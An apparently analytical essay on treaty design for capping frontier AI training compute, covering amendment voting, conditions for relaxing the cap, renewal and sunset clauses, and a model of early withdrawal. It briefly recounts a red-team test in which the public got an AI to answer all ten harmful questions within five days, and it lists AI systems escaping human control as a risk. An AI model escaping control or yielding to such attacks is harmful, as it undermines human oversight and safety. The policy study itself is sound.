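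According to the preamble, further instruments are expected to supplement the convention, so parties that want stricter rules could also add a protocol that binds only themselves. But a party that wants to remove a rule would have to either persuade every other party or leave, which requires three months' notice.

Villalobos and Maas favour a broad framework convention followed by protocols, because a single detailed treaty could fix the rules on AI for decades. Protocols can be slow to take effect, but long delays are not inevitable. The Kyoto Protocol came into force eleven years after the UN climate convention it belongs to, while the Montreal Protocol came into force only four months after the ozone convention.

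The Montreal Protocol also has a faster way to change its limits on chemicals it already covers. If consensus fails, the parties can tighten those limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The change binds every party after six months, without new ratification. An AI treaty could use such a rule for its compute threshold and require wider agreement for changes to its purpose. No single state could then block a change to the threshold, though an outvoted state would have more reason to want an exit right.

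### Conditions for loosening the limits

Members could agree in advance on what would have to change before they allowed more powerful AI, instead of setting a date. Finke reviewed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that named specific criteria for ending the treaty. The comparison in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that members would cap training compute and raise the cap in steps.

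Finke judges conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how clearly members can tell that it has been met. Sovereignty is how far it leaves states free to act on their own judgement. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
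|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to build AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

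Finke ranks the criteria in order of importance as accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but assigns no weights. Scoring high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1 makes it possible to test how much this order matters. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, but with equal weights the fixed time limit does, with 9 out of 12. Because the grades are one researcher's judgements, the scores only show that the choice depends heavily on how much members value accuracy.

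Preparedness covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with it. A council of experts could judge whether preparedness was sufficient. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter, and some would resent letting it decide. A narrower condition could require mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs. Finke does not think any of these is enough alone.

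Tests are easier to write into a treaty, but they can mislead. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on some questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a version of the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If members of a treaty had agreed to relax their limits after the first result, they would have done so too early.

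Incident counts are weaker evidence because systems built under a cap are less powerful than those developers would build without one. A year with few incidents therefore shows little about what would happen if the cap were lifted. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

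The remaining option with medium accuracy is a joint global project, which would reduce competition between developers. But if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by staying out.

### Five years, then two more or an end

Finke recommends a treaty that limits AI training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing those limits. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Individual members could withdraw earlier in an extraordinary emergency.

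The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on limits. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the limits first and postpone only the decision about when to relax them. Members would also learn how the limits affected safety research before choosing the conditions for relaxing them.

A treaty that came into force on 1 January 2028 could develop in three ways:

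| Date | Early success | Renewal | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | The new organisation starts work | The new organisation starts work | The new organisation starts work |
| 2030 | Members accept its conditions | Its experts still disagree | Members split over its first draft |
| 2031 | Developers meet the conditions and members raise the cap | It proposes conditions that some members find too lax | Companies begin planning for the end of the cap |
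| End of 2032 | Members check the results before raising the cap again | Members extend the treaty by two years | One member refuses an extension and the treaty ends |
| End of 2034 | The cap is much higher or gone | Members accept revised conditions, and the cap stays until developers meet them | Developers have been racing for two years |

The early success case would work only if the treaty let members raise the cap before the fifth year. Finke does not say whether it would, so the drafter should provide for it. In the renewal column, members might also fail to agree by the end of 2034, and Finke does not say whether they could extend the treaty again.

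The deadlock column depends on how many members must agree to the extension. If all must agree, a single government that wants to race can end the limits by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen group's agreement could be enough to move to the next phase, and the drafter could apply the same rule to the extension. That group would need to include the leading AI powers, since a treaty that continued without one of them might do little.

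### Preparing for the last day

Companies that expected the cap to end could use the final year to prepare. Suppose it would cost a company $2 billion to have an extra data centre ready, and having it on the first day after the cap ended would be worth $10 billion. The company would build the data centre if it thought the chance of expiry was above 20%. It would then have a reason to lobby against renewal, because it would gain $10 billion if the cap expired. Finke warns that a known end date gives such companies an obvious time to concentrate their lobbying.

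Research would also continue under the cap. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. If the cap then disappeared and developers used 100 times more compute, both gains would arrive almost together. Members could make the increase more gradual by letting an expiring cap double every three months. The cap would then take about twenty months to rise a hundredfold, and developers would gain less from being ready on the first day.

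Others would benefit from keeping the cap after it had stopped being useful. A company that owned the best permitted model might prefer that nobody train a better one. The organisation's staff might lose their jobs if members lifted the limits. No single group should therefore write the conditions, judge whether developers have met them and control the evidence.

An approaching end date can also encourage members to leave early. In the earlier model of whether to stay, cooperation paid a member 10 a year, an open race paid 4, and being ahead paid 30 until rivals responded. If they needed six months to respond, a government that valued future years as much as the present would stay in an agreement with no end date. Suppose instead that the agreement will certainly end in *T* years. With no notice period, the gain from leaving now is:

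*30 × 0.5 + 4 × (T − 0.5) − 10T = 13 − 6T*

A member gains from leaving early during the last 26 months of the agreement, because the race is coming anyway and the member has less cooperation left to lose. Its rivals can make the same calculation, so they may leave even earlier. A 50% chance of a two-year extension shortens this period to 14 months, and a 50% chance of a five-year extension removes it. In this example, members are safer with an end date if they believe that renewal is likely and will last.

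### When a vote can replace the right to leave

Voting can replace leaving only if a member has a realistic chance of winning and the change comes before a bad rule does serious harm. A majority vote on the compute threshold every six months might meet both conditions for most members. A review every five years that any government can block would be too slow and too easy to obstruct.

The Europeans in Intelsat had almost no alternative at first, because they could not build a rival system. The promise of renegotiation also gave them a reason to stay. A small state might likewise accept a strict exit clause in an AI agreement that promised renegotiation, provided the member favoured by the existing rules could not veto the final decision.

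Voting is a poor substitute for a right to leave in an emergency. If an outsider were months from building superintelligence, a member might not have time to persuade the others to lift the cap. A vote would also do little for a member whose rivals had secretly stopped complying. Both members would still need an exit right, as would any member that feared one government had taken control of the organisation.

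A sunset clause can protect against that last danger, which is part of MacAskill's case for temporary AI institutions. But if the limits are the only thing preventing a race, the race will start when the clause ends them. New START's limits on warheads expired on a preset date in February 2026, with no successor.

The drafter can set different defaults for the cap and for the organisation's powers if members cannot agree. The cap could continue after a deadlock but rise slowly on a published schedule, so that no member could end it at once, or keep it in place forever, by refusing to vote. Exceptional powers, such as authority to shut down another member's chips, could expire unless members renewed them. Inspection should last as long as the cap does, because members would have little reason to trust a limit that nobody could check.
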